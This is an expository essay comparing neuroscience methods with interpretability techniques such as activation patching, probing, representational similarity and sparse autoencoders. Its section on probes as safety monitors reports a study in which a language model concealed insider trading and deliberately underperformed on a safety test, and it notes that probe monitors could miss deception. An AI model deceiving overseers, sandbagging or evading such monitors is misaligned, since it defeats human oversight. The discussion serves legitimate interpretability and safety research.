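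Photographs aren't labeled with the radius and orientation of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves and varied both. The best drawings raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Artificial stimuli like these are common in visual neuroscience, and Cammarata and colleagues write that their experiments were "specifically inspired by" earlier ones on biological neurons that detect curves.

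Full access to the network also let the researchers check their methods against each other. One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations of the unit under study. Strong activations almost always went with curves, but the unit was usually inactive or only weakly active. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its average activation. Some of the rest came from images in which the sorter had missed a faint curve. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

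Even a very clear tuning curve can be misleading on its own. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor running video games. They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of the examples they show had a direct role in setting brightness. They suspected that the activity and the brightness both changed with the stage of the game.

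### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording then damaged the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time, forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* and draw the first frame. Damage to 1,560 of the transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped just one, and the rest stopped none.

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game fails if it happens to need the damaged part before the first frame. The lesion shows that the game needed the transistor under those conditions, but not what the transistor does. The result would probably not carry over to other games.

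The simulation was exact and each lesion affected only one transistor, so this criticism has little to do with poor data. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would reveal more if the experimenter could control which code the chip was running and so isolate a single operation, such as one kind of arithmetic. Brown (2014) had made a similar point with an invented story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and discovers that the video card is necessary for the display, but still does not know how a computer works.

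Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain, but argue that a method should first succeed on a system whose workings are known. They also discuss artificial networks and cite Zeiler and Fergus for a way of plotting "optimal stimuli", describing a computer vision method in the terms of neuroscience.

### Redundancy and compensation

An ablation, which removes or silences part of a network, is the counterpart of a lesion. Le Cun and colleagues borrowed the language of brain injury for the title *Optimal Brain Damage*, but their purpose was to make networks smaller. Zeiler and Fergus's ablation study also differs from a lesion experiment because they retrained each reduced network from scratch. None of these works names lesion experiments as the source of its method, so the link between lesions and ablation is an analogy.

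A part can matter even if removing it alone has no effect. Suppose two units *a* and *b* both have the value 1, and the output is the larger of the two values. Silencing either unit leaves the output at 1, but silencing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who lesioned one unit at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant.

Zeiler and Fergus's results show a similar interaction between layers. Their copy of the leading classifier had a top-five error of 18.1 per cent, which rose to 22.1 without two of its middle layers and to 22.4 without two of its last layers. Removing all four layers raised the error to 50.1 per cent, whereas adding the two separate effects would give about 26. They retrained each version, so the remaining layers could learn to do some of the missing layers' work. Jonas and Kording describe a comparable problem in brains, where healthy regions can take over from damaged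 ones.

A network can also compensate without learning anything. Let the output be *a* + *b*, where *b* = max(0, 1 − 2*a*). Normally *a* is 1, so *b* is 0 and the output is 1. If a researcher sets *a* to 0, *b* rises to 1 and the output is still 1, with no change to the weights. Because *b* was 0 in the normal run, a researcher who looked only at active units would have missed it.

The result also depends on the replacement value. If a unit's activation normally lies between 5 and 6, setting it to 0 puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Using the unit's average activation over many inputs reduces this problem, but if the activation is usually near one of two very different values, the average may never occur either.

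### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes for another input. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, illustrate it with sentences about giving. For example, a model might have to continue "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to". The right answer is "John". In a second sentence the names trade places, and the right answer is "Mary". Let *L* be the model's score for "John" minus its score for "Mary". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence, overwrites one activation with its value from the second and measures

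effect = *L* with the replacement − *L* without it

A large drop means that this activation carries information about who receives the book. The sentences have the same structure, so a part that does the same thing in both, such as keeping the grammar correct, has nearly the same activation in each, and patching it has little effect. Ablating that part would make it look necessary, like the 1,560 transistors that every game needed. Patching is therefore closer to the controlled comparison that Jonas and Kording wanted, though only for the difference between the two inputs.

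Redundancy can still hide a unit's effect, but patching in the opposite direction can reveal it. In the example where the output is the larger of *a* and *b*, suppose both units are 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. Copying *a* = 0 into the first run changes nothing, but copying *a* = 1 into the second run raises the output from 0 to 1. The first test shows that *a* = 1 is not necessary for an output of 1, and the second shows that it is sufficient. If the output were the smaller of the two values, the first patch would change the output and the second would not.

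Jafari and colleagues describe activation patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They cite Judea Pearl's book *Causality* and a 2020 study of gender bias in language models, so the method's documented source is the theory of causation, not lesion research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that computational linguists were already using interventions to check claims about individual neurons before the mechanistic interpretability community turned to language models.

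### Attribution patching

Each replacement requires another run of the model, which becomes expensive with thousands of activations to test. In 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed estimating all the effects together. If *n* is an activation and ∂*L*/∂*n* is the gradient in the original run, then

effect ≈ (*n* from the other input − *n* from the original input) · ∂*L*/∂*n*

This method, called attribution patching, takes one run for each input and one backward pass, however many activations the researcher wants to test. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes an extension that scores the connections between parts and a further version that uses integrated gradients for greater accuracy.

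The formula is the first-order term of a Taylor series. Mørch and colleagues used the same term for PET scans, where *n* is a voxel, the replacement is the voxel's average, and *L* is the training cost.

Jafari and colleagues cite earlier gradient methods from explainable AI, including those of Baehrens et al. and Simonyan et al., but not the PET paper. There is no other sign of a link, so they seem to have independently rediscovered a standard approximation.

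Each PET voxel had only a tiny influence, however, whereas attribution patching often estimates the effect of replacing a whole vector of activations at once, which can be a large change. In the compensation example, the gradient at *a* = 1 is 1, so the estimated effect of setting *a* to 0 is −1. The true effect is zero because *b* switches on, and the estimate does not include this.

### Relevance patching

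Large errors also arise from normalisation, a step in which language models rescale their activations to a standard size. In a simplified case with a single number *x*, normalisation divides *x* by its absolute value, giving 1 if *x* is positive and −1 if it is negative. Replacing 2 with −2 therefore changes the result from 1 to −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change.

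Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching, which treats the divisor as a constant. At *x* = 2 the divisor is 2, so the slope is ½. Multiplying this by the change of −4 gives −2, which is the exact effect. But the method would also estimate an effect of 2 for replacing 2 with 6, which has no real effect. It suits replacements that mainly change what an activation represents rather than its size.

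The general formula keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. An activation's relevance is the activation times its coefficient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the same procedure as taking the gradient through a replacement model that computes the same outputs but has a modified backward pass. Besides the rule for normalisation, Jafari and colleagues used a rule that holds part of each nonlinear activation function constant. In models that multiply two activations together, they also used a rule that splits the relevance equally between the two. They used no special rule for attention.

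They compared both estimates with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in eight language models. The table gives the correlations for four of these models, with attribution patching before the arrow and relevance patching after it. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and MLPs are the blocks of ordinary neurons between attention layers.

| Part of the model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
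|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was very accurate. Relevance patching's correlations with activation patching were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, and current leading models are far more capable than any of the eight. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the activation patching results would still have a correlation of 1. And because activation patching is the standard of comparison, a method that matched it perfectly would miss the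 same redundant parts.

In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of a small model that make verbs agree with their subjects. They kept the highest-scoring parts, set everything else to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Relevance patching did about as well as integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along the path for each estimate.

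This borrowing is fully documented. Jafari and Eberle belong to the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin, where Müller and others had developed relevance propagation, and Nanda co-wrote the paper with them. The method passed from explainable AI to mechanistic interpretability through both citations and people. No rule of relevance propagation has a documented origin in brain research.

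## Decoding, probing and the comparison of representations

Decoding tests whether an observer can tell from measured activity what a brain or network was processing. It is a weaker test than activation patching, which checks whether a network uses an activation. Neuroscientists disagreed about how much successful decoding reveals about whether the brain uses the decoded information, and researchers who train probes on language models later had much the same disagreement.

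### Categories and orientations from fMRI

According to *MVPA-Light*, EEG researchers had been classifying multichannel recordings since at least the 1980s, but the practice became mainstream in cognitive neuroscience only in the late 2000s. *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) first made it popular. Haxby's group thought that each category, such as faces, produces its own pattern across a wide stretch of cortex, whereas some researchers at the time held that the underside of the temporal lobe has areas dedicated to particular categories.

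Haxby and colleagues scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. They split the scanning runs into two halves and estimated the response pattern for each category in each half. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the chair pattern from one half correlated better with the chair pattern from the other half than with the shoe pattern. They got 96 per cent of comparisons right, and 94 per cent when they left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories. Using only the small region that responded most to faces, they still got 83 per cent right.

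Haxby and colleagues concluded that weak responses are "an integral part" of how the brain represents objects. Their data support only the narrower claim that weak responses differ reliably between categories. They acknowledged that the result did not explain how brain damage can selectively impair face recognition.

*Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005) tried to decode a much finer property, the orientation of lines. Cells in the visual cortex that prefer the same orientation cluster in columns, which in monkeys are only 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres wide. A voxel of 3 × 3 × 3 millimetres covers many columns, so it should respond about equally to every orientation. Kamitani and Tong guessed that each voxel still has a slight bias towards some orientations, and that a weighted sum of many such voxels could be sharply selective.

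Four people viewed striped patterns at eight orientations. A linear classifier using 400 voxels from the first two visual areas predicted the orientation with a typical error of 18 to 31 degrees, compared with about 53 for guessing. For two of the people, a classifier trained on one day still worked more than a month later. In a second experiment, the participants saw two overlapping sets of stripes and attended to one of them. A classifier trained on responses to single sets identified the attended orientation almost 80 per cent of the time, although the picture was the same whichever set they attended to.

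Kamitani and Tong insisted on a linear classifier. They shifted the stripes at random, so no weighted sum of the picture's pixels could reveal the orientation, and they checked that their classifier failed on the pixels. Its success on the voxels therefore had to come from processing in the brain. A flexible nonlinear classifier could have computed orientation from the pixels itself, and might have done the same with voxels that had no orientation preference.

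Researchers disagreed for over a decade about what gives the voxels their bias. Some attributed it to the uneven spacing of columns, others to large-scale maps in which, for example, cells prefer lines that point towards the centre of gaze. The decoder works under either explanation, so its accuracy did not show which was right. In *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017) found voxels with opposite preferences intermingled within a small patch, which large-scale maps can't fully explain.

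### Information that nobody reads

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) called the inference behind much of this research the "decoder's dictum": if an experimenter can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They think the dictum is false. The dispute depends partly on what "represents" means. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a pattern of activity represents something only if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A decoder can measure at most whether the information is available to those regions, not whether they use it.

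de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, put the point in terms of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal needs a receiver. When a classifier reads a scan, the receiver is the experimenter, whereas neuroscientists usually want to know what the rest of the cortex receives. The two can differ a lot. Kamitani and Tong's classifier pooled voxels from across the first visual area, V1, but a cell in the next area, V2, gets input from only a small part of V1. It may be that no cell in V2 could compute the sum that the classifier computed.

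Comparing a decoder's mistakes with the participant's partly tests whether the decoded activity guides the participant's answers. de-Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which Williams and colleagues could decode an object's shape from several brain areas. The decoder tended to err on the same trials and in the same way as the participant only when it used activity from the lateral occipital cortex. This makes that area a better candidate than the others for guiding the answers. The match in errors is still a correlation, though, and de-Wit and colleagues doubt that behaviour literally follows a linear classification of the whole area's activity.

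Decoding can also succeed with the wrong description of the code. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary code of numbers from their decimal features, because a systematic mapping links the two. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell ran the fMRI pattern analysis on one layer of an artificial network trained on photographs. The results were consistent with both Haxby and colleagues' study and a later study that contradicted it.

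A failure to decode information from a brain area is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. De-Wit and colleagues cite work by Dubois and colleagues on an area where single neurons fire differently to different faces but fMRI patterns do not identify the face, probably because cells with different preferences are too evenly mixed.

### Rules for causal conclusions

Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions can be drawn from encoding and decoding models. As well as distinguishing encoding from decoding, they distinguished experiments in which the condition comes before the brain activity, such as a sound the person hears, from those in which it comes after, such as which hand the person moves.

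Suppose a stimulus drives region 1, and region 1 drives region 2. Region 2 varies with the stimulus, so it is relevant for encoding. But once region 1's activity is known, region 2 adds no information about the stimulus, so it is irrelevant for decoding. This combination indicates that the stimulus affects region 2 only indirectly. If instead region 2 drives region 1 and the stimulus does not affect region 2, then region 2 is relevant only for decoding. The decoder can use it to remove variation in region 1 that is unrelated to the stimulus, much as Haufe and colleagues' filter used the heartbeat channel. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a feature provides "brain state context".

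| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Stimulus before activity | Response after activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause of the response |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

The last column is weaker because an experimenter can randomise a stimulus but not a response, so some unmeasured process might produce both the activity and the movement. "Direct" means only that no other feature in the analysis lies in between, and an unrecorded region still could. The rules also assume that the analyst has found every dependence in the data, which a finite recording never guarantees.

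Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG from 18 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They inferred that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the sensorimotor or visual cortex, and that rhythms in higher areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, changed only because other brain processes had changed.

The rules also apply to artificial networks, since nothing in them is specific to brains. A classifier that predicts a word's part of speech from a language model's activations decodes a stimulus, and one that predicts the model's answer decodes a response. The classifier's success alone does not establish a cause in either case. Unlike a neuroimaging researcher, a network researcher can then test for one by overwriting the activations.

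### From brain decoders to probes

A linear probe is the same instrument as Kamitani and Tong's classifier, with a layer's activation vector *h* in place of voxels. It computes a score for each possible label,

scores = *A* *h* + *b*

and training adjusts only the matrix *A* and the vector *b*, while the network itself stays frozen.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, write that the idea of probing "originated in neuroscience", citing Kamitani and Tong among others. They say several groups introduced it to artificial networks in 2016, including Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who probed image classifiers. (Barez and colleagues list some language probes from 2015.) Neuroscience was therefore first, but this doesn't establish that machine learning borrowed the idea, because Ivanova and colleagues offer no citation or recollection to show that the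 2016 groups had brain decoding in mind. Training a classifier on a vector is an obvious step for a machine learning researcher. The documented transfer is the 2021 paper itself, which applies neuroscientists' warnings to a practice that was already five years old.

Alain and Bengio found that object categories become easier to separate with a linear probe in deeper layers. Depth changes the form of the category information but does not add to it, because each layer is computed from the one before. A powerful enough decoder could therefore recover from an early layer anything that can be decoded from a later one, a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A probe can detect the change in form only if its own power is limited.

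Early probing studies of language models looked for grammatical properties in recurrent networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many of these studies found local features in the lower layers, as in computer vision, but that critics soon objected that they lacked proper baselines. A probe's high accuracy might reflect information in the network's representations or just what the probe had learned from its training labels.

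### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure the probe's share. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. The word "run" might always count as a preposition, whatever the sentence. There is no grammar to find in such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

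selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

All figures below are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

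The larger probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it also learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3).

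Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

That explanation also exposes a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that a probe's success on random labels isn't necessarily due to the probe alone. The control task assigns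 tags by word identity, which the representation encodes. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the representation makes words easy to tell apart, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, states from early in a chain of reasoning led to a correct immediate answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore have scored well from a state's position in the chain alone. As a control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by 0.284 on average in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they were using more than position.

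### What selectivity leaves open

A selective probe can still decode information that the network never uses. Suppose a layer has two units, one that tracks whether a sentence is positive and one that tracks whether it is long, and the output depends only on the first. A linear probe will decode length perfectly, and no control task will reveal the problem. Ivanova and colleagues cite a real example from Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that probes could decode a property that was inserted at random into the inputs and was irrelevant to the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general error as a mismatch between the claim and the quantity measured, in which a researcher reports that a concept is linearly decodable as if that meant the network computes it.

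Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of probe should depend on the research question. Any decoder will do for testing whether a property can be predicted at all, but a probe for testing whether later layers could easily use the property should resemble what those layers do. Many neuroscientists choose linear decoders because a downstream region might read its inputs that way. This argument applies poorly to language models, because most steps between their layers are nonlinear, and Ivanova and colleagues note that many computations within real neurons are nonlinear too. A linear probe therefore doesn't closely reproduce what the next layer does, though it has other merits, such as being less likely to give misleading results.

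They also recommend encoding models, which probing researchers had mostly ignored. Two sets of features may be equally decodable from a layer even when one explains far more of its activity. If phonetic features predict the activations better than syntactic ones, the layer is closer to a phonetic processor, even if a probe can decode syntax from it.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses a property. Ivanova and colleagues mention several methods for doing this, including amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues remove the activity patterns that carry a property and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The choice between filter and pattern directions matters because deleting the wrong one leaves the property in place. Even if the behaviour changes, this shows only that the property matters somewhere downstream. For example, removing part-of-speech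 information from an early layer will harm a model that processes parts of speech several layers later.

### Comparing whole representations

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out representational similarity analysis in 2008. Unlike a probe, which tests for one property at a time and needs labels, this method works with unlabelled stimuli. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as characterising a representation by the distances between the responses to a set of stimuli. For 50 pictures, these distances form a 50 × 50 table. To compare two systems, a researcher presents the same pictures to both and correlates the resulting tables.

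Researchers can compare the distances between responses across species even though nobody can say which neuron in a monkey matches which voxel in a person. The distance between the responses to a face and to a house, for example, can be measured in both. *Representational maps in the brain* recounts how Kriegeskorte's group used this to compare human fMRI with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. A layer of an artificial network also produces a table of such distances, and Nili and colleagues present testing computational models as a main purpose of the method.

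Two layers can be compared by correlating the distances between their responses to the same pictures. For example, four pictures might show an animal facing left, an animal facing right, a vehicle facing left and a vehicle facing right. In layer *X*, one unit is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and another is 1 for left and −1 for right. Layer *Y* has a single unit, identical to the first unit of *X*. In *X*, pictures that differ in one respect are 2 apart, and those that differ in both are 2.83 apart. In *Y*, the distance is 0 within a category and 2 between categories. Across the six pairs of pictures, the two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.5.

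Machine learning researchers approached the same problem with canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method that finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. In the example, it would choose the category unit in both layers and give a correlation of 1. Rescaling the units, or mixing them in any way that can be undone, doesn't change the result. But if a layer has at least as many independent units as there are stimuli, some weighted sum of them can match any set of values, so the correlation is perfect whatever the other layer's responses are. Having too many voxels and too few scans, as the PET researchers did, produces the same kind of meaningless fit. SVCCA, which Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces each layer to the directions with the most variance before looking for correlations.

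Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a third measure. Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing networks in 2019. Let *X* and *Y* now stand for tables of activations with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1. For the four pictures, *Y*ᵀ*X* is (4, 0), which makes the numerator 16. The denominator is 5.66 × 4, so CKA is 0.71.

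CKA can also be computed by making a stimulus-by-stimulus table of similarities for each layer, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, and taking the cosine between the two tables. It is therefore closely related to representational similarity analysis. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledged the connection by citing Kriegeskorte's group for the neuroscientists' name for such tables, though the formula came from machine learning research on kernels. The link to neuroscience is looser for the older measures. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace representational similarity methods in language research, including SVCCA, to the study of word meanings as vectors.

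CKA can also mislead, because it mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance, which need not be the ones that matter for the output. Multiplying the left–right unit in *X* by 3 lowers CKA from 0.71 to 0.11, even though the category unit has not changed, a linear probe reads it as easily as before, and the canonical correlation is still 1. Conversely, if one outlier stimulus produces enormous activations in both layers, it dominates both tables and pushes CKA towards 1, however little the layers agree on the other stimuli. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 critique of similarity measures by Davari and colleagues. They add that critics of word vectors had raised related worries years earlier, when they noticed that some interesting properties of the vectors had no connection with how a model behaved.

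### Probes as safety monitors

In *Decoding mental states from brain activity in humans* (2006), Haynes and Rees suggested extending brain decoding to lie detection. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried something similar on a 70-billion-parameter language model in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained linear probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive text, then tested them in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

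If deception is rare, most of the responses the probe flags will be false positives. Suppose that 100 out of a million responses are deceptive. The probe would catch nearly all of them, but with a false-positive rate of about 1% it would also flag about 10,000 others, so only about one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. A probe that takes little compute can still be useful as a first filter, with a slower check on whatever it flags. János Kramár and colleagues also found, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), that existing probes for detecting misuse performed badly when inputs were much longer than those in training.

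Whether a model uses the information a probe reads matters less when the probe is used to monitor the model than when it is used to explain how the model works. De-Wit and colleagues allow a similar exception to their own argument when the aim is to detect a lie or to tell whether a coma patient is conscious, because the experimenter is then the intended receiver of the information. A monitor could detect deception from a by-product as well as from its cause, provided the by-product and the deception always occur together.

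That proviso is hard to check in advance. Further training could remove the by-product and leave the deception, and a probe trained on instructed lies might be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Detection rates like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' can't distinguish these possibilities, because they measure only whether the signal was present in the cases tested. One could test whether the network uses the direction by deleting it and checking whether the deception stops, though a redundant copy elsewhere could hide the effect.

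## Source separation, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that someone has labelled. EEG recordings often mix signals that nobody has labelled or even listed. To separate these signals, researchers have to assume something about them, for example that they are statistically independent or that only a few are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders, which mechanistic interpretability researchers took up widely from 2023, rely on the second assumption.

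### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for weighted sums of the channels that are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one does not help to predict the others. This demands more than zero correlation. Let two independent sources each take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let two electrodes record

*x*₁ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2
*x*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √2

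Like the sources, the channels are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so a method that uses only correlations can't distinguish the mixture from the original. But the channels are not independent, because *x*₂ has to be 0 whenever *x*₁ is √2 or −√2. Unmixing the channels removes this dependence.

Many ICA algorithms use the fact that a sum of independent signals usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the signals themselves do. In the example, the average fourth power is 1 for each source, 2 for each channel and 3 for a Gaussian variable of the same variance. An algorithm can therefore search for the weighted sums of the channels that are least Gaussian.

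The search fails if the sources are Gaussian. Mixing two independent Gaussian sources as above produces two independent Gaussian channels, so the data don't show that any mixing took place. ICA's identifiability conditions, under which the data determine the sources, therefore allow at most one Gaussian source. The sources must also be independent, there must be at least as many channels as sources, no source's pattern may be a weighted sum of the others' patterns, and the mixing must stay the same throughout the recording. Even then, the data don't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. For example, doubling a source and halving its pattern leaves the recording unchanged.

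In EEG, the samples are moments in time. Analysts often use ICA to find and subtract eye blinks, which suit the method because they are strongly non-Gaussian and mostly unrelated to brain rhythms. fMRI has far more voxels than scans, so analysts usually treat the voxels as the samples and look for maps that are independent across space. The independence assumption can fail in either case. If a person blinks every time a picture appears, the blink and the visual response occur together, and the algorithm may separate them incorrectly.

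For neural networks, the most serious restriction of ordinary ICA is the number of components it can find. It can find at most 512 in a layer of 512 neurons, but the layer may represent thousands of things.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding has no such limit. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in 1996 in a study of natural images. They looked for a set of small image elements that could reproduce any patch of a photograph using only a few elements at a time. The elements they found resembled the preferred stimuli of simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle.

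O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the quantity to minimise as

Σ ( ‖*x* − *Dα*‖² + *λ*‖*α*‖₁ )

where the sum runs over all data points *x*. The columns of the dictionary *D* are its elements, or atoms, and the code *α* gives the amount of each atom in *x*. The first term measures how badly the atoms reconstruct the data point. The second adds up the absolute values of the code, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets its weight. Learning alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, the algorithm finds the best code for each data point, and with the codes fixed, it improves the dictionary. The atoms keep a length of 1, since the code could otherwise shrink simply because the atoms grew.

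Computer scientists call the whole problem dictionary learning. Compressed sensing is the theory of the inner step, in which the dictionary is already known.

### When the data determine the code

An overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than dimensions, allows infinitely many exact codes for the same data point. Sparsity can single out one of them if the dictionary's spark is large enough. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2*k*, no data point has two different codes with *k* or fewer active atoms. Subtracting one such code from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*k* atoms that equals zero, so those atoms would be linearly dependent and the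 spark would be at most 2*k*.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so theorists often use the restricted isometry property:

(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖² for every sufficiently sparse code *z*

Roughly, the atoms in any small group must be nearly at right angles to each other. Random dictionaries usually have this property if the number of dimensions is at least on the order of *K* log(*N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of atoms and *K* is the number active at once. For 100,000 atoms with 50 active, this is about 380 dimensions, times a constant. Sparse codes over a very large dictionary can therefore be recovered from far fewer measurements than there are atoms.

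*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) cites classical results showing that the data determine the dictionary itself if they are sparse and varied enough. Suppose every data point in a three-dimensional space combines two atoms. The points then lie on planes, one for each pair of atoms. The plane for atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane for atoms 1 and 3 in a line, which gives the direction of atom 1. But if atoms 1 and 2 only appeared together, the data would show a single plane for them, and many other pairs of directions in that plane would fit just as well.

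### Superposition and the autoencoders of 2023

Interpretability researchers arrived at this problem because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues had suggested that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, which they called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so features interfere, but the interference is tolerable if few of them are active at once. On this account, an activation vector is a sparse sum of atoms from an overcomplete dictionary. Researchers want to recover the sparse code from the neurons' mixed activity, whereas neuroscientists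 usually think of the neurons themselves as the sparse code for a stimulus.

Neurons can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on–off neuron and four equally likely features. Only one feature occurs at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features.

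A sparse autoencoder looks for the dictionary with a small network of its own. In Bricken and colleagues' version, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)
*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*

and training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁

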